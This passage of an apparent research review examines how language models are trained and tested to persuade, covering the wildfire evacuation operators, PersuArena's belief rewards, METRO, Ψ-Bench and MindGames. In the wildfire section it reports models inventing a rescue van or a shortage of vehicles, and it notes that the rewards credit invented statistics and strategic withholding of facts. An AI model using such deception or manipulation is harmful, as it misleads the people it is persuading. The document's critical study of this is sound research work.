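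The researchers also tested each of the five styles on each resident, keeping to one style throughout a conversation. The success rate was 51 per cent. They call this the mismatched baseline, although it includes matched cases, such as Bob hearing Bob's style. Among the five original residents, operators succeeded in 20 of 25 conversations with the resident's own style and in 37 of 100 with another resident's, but never when they used Bob's style on Lindsay.

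Using the wrong style appears to make the operator less persuasive, but even the best of the five did worse than no assigned style. Lindsay's style persuaded 72 per cent of residents when the operator used it throughout, while the plain model, with no assigned style, persuaded 88 per cent, nearly as many as DiPS. Much of DiPS's advantage over random choice may come from avoiding styles that reduce persuasion.

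It is also unclear whether changing style during a conversation helped. If the best fixed style for each resident is chosen afterwards, those styles together succeed in 45 of 50 conversations, the same number as DiPS. Choosing afterwards overstates how well the fixed styles work, because each had only five conversations per resident. Still, DiPS may gain more from finding a style that suits the resident than from changing it when they object. Testing a version that chose a style after the resident's first reply and then kept it would help to separate the two effects.

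### Why human operators did better

In the older simulation, human operators persuaded residents in 68 of 76 conversations, or 89 per cent. When people played the same four characters, the three model operators together persuaded them in 56 of 78 conversations, or 72 per cent.

| Resident | Human operators | Model operators |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | 77% (20 of 26) | 78% (7 of 9) |
| Lindsay | 100% (12 of 12) | 82% (37 of 45) |
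| Niki | 100% (9 of 9) | 50% (3 of 6) |
| Ross | 93% (27 of 29) | 50% (9 of 18) |

The overall figures make the gap look smaller than it is, because more than half of the models' conversations were with Lindsay, who was fairly easy to persuade. If the models had talked to the same mix of residents as the human operators, their success rate would have been about 65 per cent.

Conversations failed partly because the models did not make concrete commitments. A human operator told Ross almost at once that a van was coming, and he agreed to leave within seven turns. The plain model kept ordering him to evacuate, though he had said that his van had stopped. When he asked for a rescue vehicle, it answered, "Rescue units are overwhelmed and cannot send a vehicle." He pointed out that his passengers used walkers and wheelchairs, and the conversation reached the 15-turn limit without success. DiPS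 convinced two of the six people who played Ross, the plain model three, and retrieval four.

The human operators had a vehicle to send, but the models' instructions listed none, so a model that promised Ross a van was making it up, and the one that refused him had invented the shortage. A test that counts only agreement rewards the false promise, even though in a real fire Ross might wait for a van that never came. A model connected to a real dispatch system could make promises it could keep, which would make for a fairer comparison with the human operators.

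The other cause was difficulty with residents who behaved unexpectedly. The models succeeded in 77 to 84 per cent of conversations when participants behaved as their character's profile suggested, but in only 47 to 60 per cent when participants made new demands or otherwise departed from the expected behaviour. Adaptation should help most with unexpected objections. However, some of the drop may have occurred because participants who were determined not to leave were more likely to think of new demands.

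The two sets of conversations also differed in who played the residents. The human operators spoke to experimenters who had a fixed set of recorded lines, while the models exchanged typed messages with participants who could write anything. The human operators might have found those participants harder to persuade too.

### Other systems that choose a strategy each turn

DiPS is one of several recent systems that select a strategy before writing each reply. In *PersuaRL*, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained a program to decide which of four specialised models to consult when selling motor insurance. These models identify the customer's intention, mood and important terms, and suggest a persuasion strategy. People rated one version's handling of resistance at 4.46 out of 5, compared with 3.38 for the same language model with ordinary training. However, the customer's next line was already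 written, which is the same weakness as in the counselling test with fixed transcripts.

*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) uses the PersuasionForGood donation conversations to train a system that chooses among 27 strategies. The system updates an estimate of its counterpart's personality at every turn. Its training penalises cases where someone changes their mind about donating, which is sensible because some people in the original study broke their promises to donate.

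The evidence that the system works is weak, because the researchers tested it on simulated people and scored it with predicted rewards. The predictions accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in whether real people agreed and about 16 per cent of the variation in donations. In a sample conversation, the system asked how much the simulated person would give, and the simulated person started to act as the persuader, replying, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?"

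Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *METRO*, tested their system with people, but only five. METRO groups similar moments from past conversations and records which sequences of strategies tended to succeed after them. During a new conversation, it finds the most similar group and suggests a next step and a longer plan to the language model. The table shows success rates for METRO and a plain model in two tasks, asking for donations and haggling over a price.

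| Task and persuader | Simulated counterparts | People |
|---|---|---|
| Donations, plain model | 62% | 33% |
| Donations, METRO | 78% | 66% |
| Haggling, plain model | 19% | 28% |
| Haggling, METRO | 58% | 48% |

METRO was ahead in every comparison, so the simulation correctly showed which system was better, but not by how much. For donations, METRO led by 16 percentage points with simulated counterparts and 33 with people. For haggling, it led by 39 points in simulation and 20 with people.

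### What simulated counterparts get wrong

The DiPS simulator had the opposite problem. Simulated residents and people agreed to leave at the same average rate across the three operators, 74 per cent, but the operators ranked in a different order with simulated residents than with people. A researcher who checked only the average would have thought the simulator accurate. Simulated counterparts need to respond realistically to different kinds of persuasion, and a matching average does not guarantee this.

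Language models may not respond to persuasion as people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' and people's judgments of single persuasive messages and found only slight agreement, between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A persuader trained against such models could learn to quote experts to someone who needed reassurance.

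Simulated people also tend to be too cooperative. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulated customers. The customer-service model, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.

GPT-4o, one of the models playing customers, was polite in 49 per cent of its messages, compared with 15 per cent for people. Only 1 per cent of its messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. Simulated customers volunteered details and rarely blamed the assistant when something went wrong. The people were also playing roles, so real customers with their own money at stake might be even more difficult.

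Using a more capable model does not reliably solve the problem, and neither does telling it to act more like a person. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a character description based on their findings, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real people and 24 simulated users outside customer service, in coding and writing tasks.

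Researchers have therefore started to simulate difficult users. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) created users who ask for unavailable services, wander off the subject, lose patience or send incomplete messages. Wandering off the subject, as Jun does when he asks about the canteen, reduced the assistants' success rates the most, by an average of 29 per cent relative to their rates with cooperative users. Impatient users made the assistants apologise more, which used up their limited number of steps and could make the users angrier.

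In Shim and colleagues' study, a small model trained only on cooperative conversations succeeded 92 per cent of the time with cooperative users, but 61 per cent of the time when users asked for something unavailable. Adding uncooperative conversations to its training raised the lower figure to 86 per cent. However, these users wanted the assistant's help, so they were difficult to serve but were not resisting persuasion.

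Simulated users scripted to be difficult can also become caricatures. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a way to base their difficulty on real conversations. A program repeatedly rewrites the simulated users' instructions, keeping versions that resemble real users and cover more of the variety among them. The resulting characters include a distracted commuter and a sceptic who guards personal information. Some give only one detail at a time or push back when the assistant makes a mistake.

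People reading transcripts judged these simulated users to be human 80 per cent of the time, about as often as they did real people. They judged the standard simulated users to be human 47 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained one assistant with only the standard users and another with a mixture of both kinds. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the assistant trained on the mixture completed 36.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 29.5 per cent for the other. The assistant trained on the mixture also took unwanted actions in fewer chats, 10 per cent compared with 19 per cent.

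## Training a persuader against hidden kinds of resistance

Practice against resistance might improve a persuader, just as practice with difficult simulated users may improve an assistant. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a simulation called PersuArena, in which every counterpart has a reason for resisting that the persuader has to discover. They trained a small model in it, rewarding it whenever a counterpart's beliefs moved in the model's favour.

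In one scenario, Elena Hartley, a hospital's chief medical officer, must persuade Marcus Webb, its head of critical care, to adopt a new way of detecting sepsis in place of a method he helped develop. Her strongest argument is that the hospital could lose its status as a top-level trauma centre if he refuses, but Webb has hidden instructions to resist harder at any hint that the change is for administrative reasons. He is also hiding that his method led to complications in two patients last year, and he fears that a change would reopen the review of those cases.

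PersuArena has 120 test scenarios, drawn from healthcare, finance, workplaces, education and personal relationships. One language model plays the persuader and another plays the counterpart.

### Four kinds of resistance

| Hidden kind | Why the counterpart resists | Reply it calls for | Share of test scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched belief | Is certain that the persuader is wrong | Evidence | 37.5% |
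| Identity threat | Would have to go against their view of themselves | A way to agree without losing face | 30.0% |
| Autonomy resistance | Dislikes pressure, however good the argument | A real choice | 18.3% |
| Ambivalent avoidance | Wants things that conflict, and so puts off deciding | Help in stating the conflict and settling it | 14.2% |

Marta objects to being told what goes into her body, which is a clear case of autonomy resistance. Jun would fit ambivalent avoidance if he wanted the vaccine but feared needles, though not if he had just never got round to booking. Owen doesn't fit any of the four kinds, which all describe a counterpart who cares about the decision, and 95 per cent of the test scenarios involve high stakes.

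The researchers wanted commands and repeated arguments to increase the counterpart's resistance, as theories of reactance and inoculation predict. If the persuader repeated a strategy more than twice without progress, they wanted that strategy to stop working on the counterpart permanently. They also wanted trust to be easier to lose than to gain.

These rules, however, are only instructions to the model playing the counterpart. No program counts the strategies or keeps a score for trust, so the researchers rely on the model to follow the instructions as it processes the conversation. For every persuader tested, at least 15 per cent of turns left the counterpart less persuaded than before, but this does not show that pressure or repetition was the cause.

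A conversation can end in five ways:

- The counterpart accepts, with every concern resolved.
- The counterpart accepts on condition that one outside item, such as a written quote, checks out.
- The counterpart rejects the proposal.
- The counterpart ends the conversation without an answer, because it has stalled or they need time to think.
- The turns run out while the counterpart is still undecided.

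The results combine the last two as "pending", which would probably include Jun's promise to sort it out after the holidays. A first or second rejection does not end the conversation, so the persuader has a chance to recover. After a conditional acceptance, it has about two more turns to win full acceptance.

### A reward for each turn

The final result of a conversation doesn't show which of the persuader's messages helped, so the training method, PROBE-RPO, checks the counterpart's beliefs after every turn. A program makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds a yes/no question, and reads the probability that the counterpart's model assigns to each answer. It then deletes the copy so that the question doesn't affect the rest of the conversation.

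There are three questions. They ask whether the persuader understands what worries the counterpart, whether its approach is effective and suitable, and whether the counterpart feels more open to the proposal than before. The reward comes from three short formulas:

score for each question = probability of yes − probability of no

belief = average of the three scores

reward for the turn = (belief after the turn − belief before it) / 2

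Suppose Hartley asks Webb which of his patients the new method would miss. The scores in the table are invented.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Does she understand my worries? | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Is her approach effective and suitable? | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Am I more open to the proposal? | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Average (belief) | −0.87 | −0.57 |

The probability of yes on the first question has risen from 10 to 40 per cent. This raises belief by 0.30 and gives a reward of 0.15, even though Webb is no more open to the proposal than before. If Hartley then brings up the hospital's trauma status and all three scores return to their starting values, the reward for that turn is −0.15.

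Because the persuader is rewarded for the change in belief rather than its level, it gets no credit for a counterpart who was receptive from the start. It also gains nothing by prolonging the conversation, since the rewards add up to half the difference between the final and initial beliefs.

Real scores are usually more extreme than these. In 83 per cent of readings, the score was above 0.95 or below −0.95, so belief tends to jump. In one test conversation, a lab manager tried to persuade a senior scientist to have a result replicated before publishing it. The scientist resisted any kind of pressure. The manager's first two messages earned almost nothing. The third proposed a 30-day plan with no forms or committees and earned 0.716. The fourth left the terms to the scientist and earned 0.242, and the scientist accepted on the next turn.

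The persuader is also rewarded for the final result, because a counterpart can warm to it without ever deciding. Acceptance scores 3, conditional acceptance 1, a pending decision −1 and rejection −3. A model judge then adds or subtracts up to 2 points based on the quality of the persuader's strategy. The main version halves the belief rewards, so Hartley's 0.15 adds only 0.075 to the total.

Such small amounts matter because the model attempts each scenario four times and learns from the differences between its attempts. If all four earn the same final reward, that reward gives it nothing to learn from. This happened in 21 per cent of cases in training without belief rewards and 10 per cent with them. In most of that 10 per cent, the belief rewards still differed between attempts.

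### Fewer stalled conversations

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and used the larger Qwen3-14B to play the counterparts. The table compares the trained Qwen3-4B with versions trained on other rewards and with models that received the same instructions but no training for the task.

| Persuader | Accepted | Accepted with a condition | Pending | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
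| Qwen3-4B before training | 5.0% | 25.0% | 65.8% | 4.2% |
| Trained with PROBE-RPO | 52.5% | 20.8% | 17.5% | 9.2% |
| Trained on the result and the judge's score | 35.8% | 20.8% | 39.2% | 4.2% |
| Trained on the result only | 24.2% | 18.3% | 49.2% | 8.3% |
| Trained on belief rewards only | 19.2% | 37.5% | 35.8% | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, untrained | 25.8% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, untrained | 25.0% | 35.8% | 33.3% | 5.8% |

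Adding belief rewards to the best outcome-only training raised full acceptance by 16.7 percentage points and rejections by 5.0 points, while conditional acceptance stayed the same. The share of pending conversations, in which the person had not yet decided, fell by 21.7 points, which accounts for both increases.

Its conversations were also shorter, averaging 5.7 turns compared with 8.1 before training, so it did not succeed by wearing counterparts down. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a milder version of the untrained model's problem. It faced the same senior scientist as the trained model, and by turn six all three belief scores were close to their maximum. The scientist then spent four turns promising to review the plan, and the conversation ended without a decision.

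The trained model's lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 shrinks to 73 per cent against 62 if conditional acceptances count as successes. Neither Haiku nor GPT-5.6 Luna was among the strongest models available in late 2026, so the comparison does not show that a small trained model can beat the best general ones.

A full acceptance may also be worse for the counterpart than a conditional one. It is sensible to want to see a contract before investing, but the persuader gets three times the reward if the counterpart commits without seeing it. Neither the three questions nor the judge's criteria cover whether the persuader's facts and promises are true, so an invented statistic could be rewarded as much as a real one. Similarly, a promise of an imaginary van would have counted as a success in the wildfire experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a question about whether the counterpart feels pressured,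 so that pushing too hard would lower the persuader's reward, but they did not test this.

### When belief rewards count for too much

Doubling the weight of the belief rewards removed most of the benefit. The best version at the doubled weight reached 30.0 per cent acceptance, below the 35.8 per cent for training without belief rewards. Yet it moved counterparts' beliefs as far as the successful version did, to an average of 0.67.

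The three questions barely distinguish a counterpart who accepts from one who accepts with a condition. In the successful training run, the total belief reward averaged 0.479 in conversations that ended in acceptance and 0.461 in those that ended in conditional acceptance. The model has therefore received almost all of the belief reward by the time someone is ready to agree with one reservation. A model rewarded mostly for belief gains little more by securing full acceptance.

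An analysis of 5,108 messages supports this. Messages that spelled out who would do what, and when, were associated with a 16-point higher chance of acceptance, but received the least belief reward of any type. Open questions about the counterpart's concerns received the most, but had no significant link with acceptance. A persuader rewarded only for raising belief will therefore learn to ask about concerns and seldom propose specific actions. The counsellor models trained against confrontation had a similar problem.

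The mistake would have been hard to spot during training, because the full-weight version had the highest acceptance rate on the training scenarios, at up to 58 per cent, but the lowest on the test scenarios. However, each weight had only one training run, and the researchers picked the best stage of each run by its results on the test scenarios, so the figures may overstate how well all three versions perform. The half-weight model did score nearly as well ten training steps later, at 50.8 per cent.

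### Asking first, then proposing

About 80 per cent of the trained model's first messages contained an open question about the counterpart's concerns. The model then asked far fewer questions, while it offered more concrete plans and asked for a decision more often, with both peaking in the middle of the conversation. Before training, the model also asked fewer questions as the conversation went on, but it offered far fewer plans and relied more on telling counterparts that the choice was theirs.

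Liu and colleagues write that the model learned this order without any instruction about it. But the prompt for every persuader, trained or not, includes instructions to ask about concerns before arguing, to justify a request before making it, and to switch quickly when an argument fails. The judge also gave higher scores for asking first and for changing strategy after resistance. The model seems more likely to have learned to follow its instructions well than to have discovered the order itself.

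This pattern could come from adaptation or from a good fixed sequence, depending on whether the model's plans reflect the counterpart's answers. The paper reports how often the model used each kind of message at each turn, but not whether it gave more evidence to counterparts with entrenched beliefs or more choice to those who disliked pressure. It also includes no version that picks its moves at random or follows a script, whereas the test of DiPS at least included random choice.

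The lab manager's conversation looks like adaptation, since a scientist who resents pressure would want to be handed the decision. But one well-chosen example cannot show how often models adapt. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of ordinary conversations, gives some reason to doubt that they do. It found that the user's conversational style had relatively little influence on the kind of persuasive strategy a model used, while the topic and the model mattered much more.

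A persuader's reply may suit the counterpart without being based on what the counterpart has said, because the persuader's instructions already suggest how to approach them. When the researchers generated the scenarios, they asked for persuader goals that included the questions and reframing the hidden resistance called for. Hartley's instructions, for example, tell her to understand Webb's clinical objections and to show that the new method does not invalidate his earlier work.

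A cleaner test would keep the scenario and the persuader's instructions the same, change only the hidden resistance, and see whether the persuader's second and third messages changed with it.

### Results for each kind of resistance

The appendices report acceptance for each kind of resistance. The first two columns of numbers come from all 120 scenarios, with the standard counterpart, Qwen3-14B. The last two come from a subset of 60 scenarios, with other models as the counterpart.

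| Hidden kind | Claude Haiku 4.5 persuading Qwen | Trained model persuading Qwen | Trained model persuading GPT-5.6 Luna | Trained model persuading Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched belief | 22.2% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Identity threat | 36.1% | 63.9% | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| Autonomy resistance | 18.2% | 40.9% | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| Ambivalent avoidance | 23.5% | 23.5% | 62.5% | 50.0% |

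With Qwen as the counterpart, training helped with every kind of resistance, but the trained model was no better than Haiku at persuading ambivalent counterparts. Most of these counterparts stayed undecided or attached a condition, as Jun might, and none rejected the proposal. A fixed sequence might produce this result, because a detailed plan does little for someone who hasn't worked out what they want.

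The sample is too small to support that explanation, however. There were only 17 ambivalent counterparts, and each persuader won over four of them. The pattern also changed with the model playing the counterpart. When Haiku played it, identity threat was the hardest kind of resistance to overcome and autonomy resistance was the easiest. The same hidden instructions evidently produce different behaviour in different models, so these figures reflect the model playing the counterpart as much as the kind of resistance.

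Overall, the trained model won full acceptance from 75 per cent of counterparts played by GPT-5.6 Luna and 45 per cent of those played by Haiku, compared with 38 and 28 per cent for the best untrained persuader. It had not faced these counterparts in training, so it had learned more than how to exploit one model's quirks.

All of these counterparts were language models. Nobody tested the trained persuader on people, and no human experts checked whether the profiles were realistic. It is also unclear whether the reward would work with people, who cannot reveal the probability of their next word, so researchers would have to ask them what they believe. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a platform that collects such reports during four-turn conversations with GPT-5. In 255 completed conversations, beliefs followed different paths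 from person to person, which a survey before and after would have missed. However, asking people repeatedly might itself affect what they believe, unlike the private questions in PersuArena.

### Choosing from a list of strategies

Most earlier attempts to train adaptive persuaders were based on simpler ideas of what a persuader should adapt to. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models try to persuade copies of themselves to accept false claims, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris rather than Munich. The persuader sent a single message, and succeeded if the listener then gave the false answer.

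The researchers supplied 11 strategies, including appeals to authority, flattery, repetition, scarcity (presenting the information as rare or exclusive) and fluency (clear, memorable wording). No strategy was best for every model and subject. With Llama, for example, fluency worked best for facts about people and scarcity for facts about places. The researchers therefore taught models to choose a strategy themselves, using preference training that paired messages that had succeeded with messages that had failed on the same fact.

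The paper reports that this made the models significantly more persuasive. That was often true when the prompt told them which strategy to use, but their results when they could choose freely are a better test of whether they learned to choose. The table's last column gives the untrained model's success rate with its best single strategy.

| Model | Free choice, before training | Free choice, after training | Told to use one strategy, no training |
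|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0% | 30.2% | 41.6% (scarcity) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.4% | 40.8% | 55.3% (repetition) |
| Falcon3-7B | 68.1% | 69.6% | 76.1% (fluency) |

Training barely helped two of the models and made the third worse. For all three, using the same strategy every time worked better than the trained model's own choices. Training also changed the models' choice of strategy very little. Llama, for example, relied on well-reasoned argument in 71 per cent of its messages before training and 67 per cent afterwards.

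Because there is only one message, the persuader never sees any resistance. Even if the training had worked better, it would have taught the models to match a strategy to a fact. A persuader could plan this kind of adaptation to the topic in advance.

### One round or three

A persuader needs a second turn to respond to an objection. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, compared one-round conversations with three-round ones. They drew on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how someone can influence a rational person by choosing what information to reveal.

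Suppose 30 of a dealer's 100 used cars are sound, and a buyer will take a car only if it has at least an even chance of being sound. A dealer who tells the truth about every car sells 30. If the dealer instead commits openly to recommending the 30 sound cars and 30 of the bad ones, the dealer sells 60, because buyers who know the policy still see an even chance that a recommended car is sound. In versions of the theory where persuasion takes place over time, the persuader can also benefit from holding information back until it will have the most effect.

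The experiments followed the theory only loosely. The persuader argued for a controversial claim, and the counterpart, usually Llama-3.1-8B, rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7. The table shows the average gain in this rating.

| Persuader | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | −0.01 | 0.21 |
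| Llama-3.2-3B after reinforcement learning | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Cheng and You interpret the larger gains over three rounds as a sign that models are more persuasive when they can adapt. But the extra rounds also allow more arguments, and the study did not compare the three rounds with three messages written in advance.

The choice of counterpart also affected the results. When Mistral-7B played the counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.48 points in a single round and 1.81 in three, so most of Mistral-7B's change of opinion happened without DeepSeek-R1 having a chance to adapt.

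The researchers' further evidence is that larger models' messages became less alike as the conversation went on. Avoiding repetition is useful, especially if repeated arguments backfire, but a persuader working through a list of unrelated points would also produce varied messages. The counterparts were also instructed to be rational and hard to manipulate. They asked for evidence, and the persuaders mostly supplied it. Nobody in the experiment behaved like Marta or Jun. The 45 people in the study judged whether the counterparts' changes of opinion were reasonable, and did not take part in the conversations.

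### Giving the persuader information about the counterpart

Another approach is to tell the persuader more about its counterpart. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) had a small model list likely objections to its claim. A separate program then estimated how strongly the counterpart currently agreed with each objection, and the model used these estimates to write its next message.

They also rewarded changes in belief at each turn, more than a year before PROBE-RPO. The reward was the fraction of the remaining distance to full agreement that a turn covered. On a scale from 0 to 1, raising agreement from 0.2 to 0.6 gives a reward of 0.5, as does raising it from 0.6 to 0.8.

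The study tested fairly directly whether knowing the counterpart's views helps, by comparing models trained with this reward alone to models that also received the estimates. Over three turns each, the estimates increased the average shift in agreement from 14.6 to 17.5 percentage points for a Qwen persuader and from 21.8 to 24.4 for a Llama one. But the versions without estimates did better in five of the 18 combinations of persuader, counterpart and topic set. With Llama as the counterpart, the Qwen persuader did worse with the estimates on all three sets of topics. The researchers had trained against a different counterpart, so the estimates may have been less accurate for Llama, or the persuader may have learned to use them in ways that suited only the counterpart it trained against.

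*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of such information more widely. It has 690 test cases in which a model debates an opinion, counsels a client or makes an everyday request. Each simulated client has a hidden profile with details such as occupation, personality and way of speaking. The researchers also told the clients to be stubborn.

In one debate, a client mentioned working as a lab technician, and the persuader persuaded them by separating a metaphor from the literal facts. In a less successful conversation, the persuader suggested keeping a journal, which was reasonable advice but didn't suit a client who wanted quick results.

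The ten models tested wrote good arguments but persuaded only moderately well. GPT-5.1 had the highest average score for effect, 5.79 out of 9. When the researchers showed the persuaders the clients' profiles, scores for effect rose by an average of 18 per cent. They also gave two of the models the wrong profile, or a profile that another model had inferred from the conversation.

| Profile the persuader received | Effect, Qwen3-8B | Effect, DeepSeek-V3.2 |
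|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 4.47 |
| The client's real profile | 4.80 | 5.30 |
| Somebody else's profile | 3.74 | 4.56 |
| A profile inferred by a trained 4-billion-parameter model | 4.26 | 5.05 |

The wrong profile helped little or not at all, so the gain came mainly from accurate information about the client. The inferred profiles are the more interesting result because that information came from the conversation itself. Reading the messages was evidently not enough for either persuader, since both did better when another model read the same messages and worked out what they revealed about the client.

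DeepSeek-V3.2 simulated all the clients and judged the results, so a persuader might score well by doing what works on that one model. In a small check with people, five participants held 50 debates with one persuader, and then simulated clients based on their profiles debated the same topics. The average scores were similar, but scores for individual conversations were only moderately correlated (0.45 for effect).

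In another experiment, the researchers extended the debates to six turns. Scores for tailoring arguments to the client levelled off earlier than scores for persuasive effect, so the models kept persuading in later turns but did little more to personalise their arguments.

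## Whether models find out what the other side knows and wants

Persuaders in Ψ-Bench did better when the researchers gave them a profile of the client. The nurse has no profile of Owen, so she has to find out from him whether he lives with an elderly parent before she decides which facts about flu to give him.

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to understand people's behaviour in terms of what they know, believe and want. Most tests of it make the test-taker a spectator. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and someone moves it to a box. The test-taker is then asked where Sally will look for it. They can answer correctly by assuming that people look for things where they last saw them, and they don't have to ask Sally anything or change her mind.

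Planning theory of mind is more demanding. It means finding out what another person knows and wants, and using that to plan how to change their mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with a game called MindGames.

### How MindGames works

The persuader and the counterpart discuss three proposals on a topic such as school lunches, ocean energy or the development of the Moon. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. The persuader has all nine and the counterpart has five. Each player likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute. The persuader has eight messages to get the counterpart to choose the persuader's favourite proposal.

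In the first experiment, the counterpart was a program with fixed rules. It added a point for each effect it liked, subtracted one for each it disliked, counted missing facts as zero, and picked the proposal with the highest total. If the top proposals tied, it kept its earlier choice. It accepted everything the persuader told it as true and answered questions truthfully, but gave no information unless asked.

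The next table shows an invented game that meets the researchers' conditions. The counterpart likes all three attributes, so +1 is good for it and −1 is bad. Asterisks mark the four facts the counterpart does not know.

| Proposal | School budget | Student choice | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1* | −1 |
| B | 0 | +1* | +1* |
| C | −1* | +1 | 0 |

The persuader likes a healthy budget and student choice and is indifferent to animal welfare. A is therefore worth 2 to the persuader, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. The counterpart's totals depend on what the persuader discloses:

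| What the counterpart has been told | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises student choice | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, because of the tie |
| A raises student choice, and C hurts the budget | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

To win, the persuader has to disclose one fact about proposal A and one about proposal C, and say nothing about proposal B. Praising A alone is not enough. Criticising C alone would leave all three proposals at zero, and the counterpart would still choose C. If the persuader discloses everything, the counterpart chooses B. When the persuader wins, the counterpart ends up with a better proposal than the one it started with, but not the best one for it.

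The counterpart's values change from game to game, and some are odd, such as one counterpart's dislike of student achievement. A fact that helps the persuader in one game can therefore hurt the persuader's case in the next, so no standard pitch works every time.

In the shown condition, the persuader can see the counterpart's values and the five facts it has, so it can win with one message, such as "A gives students more choice, and C costs the school money." In the hidden condition, the persuader sees neither. It has to ask what the counterpart knows and likes, work out which two facts would change its choice, and hold back the others.

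A persuader could also win by luck. Two of the nine facts are needed, two must stay unsaid, and the counterpart already has the other five. If a persuader discloses n facts at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of winning is:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance that neither harmful fact comes out. The part in brackets is the chance that both needed facts come out, given that neither harmful one has. The result peaks at 7.5 per cent, with six disclosures. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the formula treats a game as lost if one harmful fact comes out, and in the example one fact about B would only bring B level with A. The researchers used 10 per cent as the chance benchmark in the first experiment and 7.5 per cent in the others.

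### Persuading a rational program

The model was OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025 that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It played about 200 games in each condition. Moore and colleagues compared these with 401 games that 124 people had played for an earlier study.

| Persuader | Success, shown | Success, hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |

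When players could see what the counterpart knew and wanted, o3 was about three times as successful as people, but it did no better than chance when this information was hidden. In the hidden condition, people disclosed an average of 2.5 facts per game and won 29 per cent of games. By the formula, two or three random disclosures would win between 2 and 5 per cent, so people's results took some skill. o3 disclosed an average of 5.3 facts and won roughly 7 per cent of games, about the same as five random disclosures would.

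In one hidden game about AI policy, o3 opened by recommending proposal A because it would speed up development and increase public trust. The counterpart disliked both, but o3 did not ask whether it wanted either until its fourth message. By then o3 had spent half the conversation giving the counterpart reasons to reject A, and it lost. A person who won in the same condition began by asking the counterpart what it was choosing and what it liked and disliked, and presented the facts afterwards.

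People did only modestly well, and being shown what the counterpart knew and wanted did not help them. Some participants never won a game, while others won every game they played. The researchers suspect that many had trouble understanding the instructions, and players had to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information. o3's lead in the shown condition may therefore be due as much to people's difficulty tracking the information as to any insight into the counterpart.

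*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the human games and tested OpenAI's older o1-preview. The model won 78 per cent of games in the shown condition. In the hidden condition it won between 10 and 20 per cent, which was not significantly above chance. The range is given because the paper's figures conflict.

The earlier study also measured success after each message. In the hidden condition, no human persuader had won after one message, but 20 per cent had by the third and 29 per cent by the eighth. The models did about as well with one message as with eight, so seven more chances to learn about the counterpart barely helped them. o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people, and in about an eighth of hidden games it revealed so much that it could no longer win.

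### Persuading people

In the second experiment, people played the program's part. The researchers gave each of them a set of values and five facts, and paid them a one-dollar bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third experiment, the counterparts acted on their own views, which they had given in a survey beforehand, so a persuader could also win by changing what the counterpart cared about.

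The experiments had 152 and 79 participants, some acting as persuaders and others as counterparts. Participants did not know whether they were dealing with a person or a model.

| Counterpart | Persuader | Success, shown | Success, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People playing a role | People | 35% (22 of 62) | 34% (15 of 44) |
| People playing a role | o3 | 66% (23 of 35) | 51% (22 of 43) |
| People with their own views | People | 54% (26 of 48) | 37% (21 of 57) |
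| People with their own views | o3 | 94% (17 of 18) | 43% (10 of 23) |

o3 was ahead of human persuaders in every comparison, but significantly so only in the shown condition. In the hidden condition, where it had failed against the program, it now won around half of its games.

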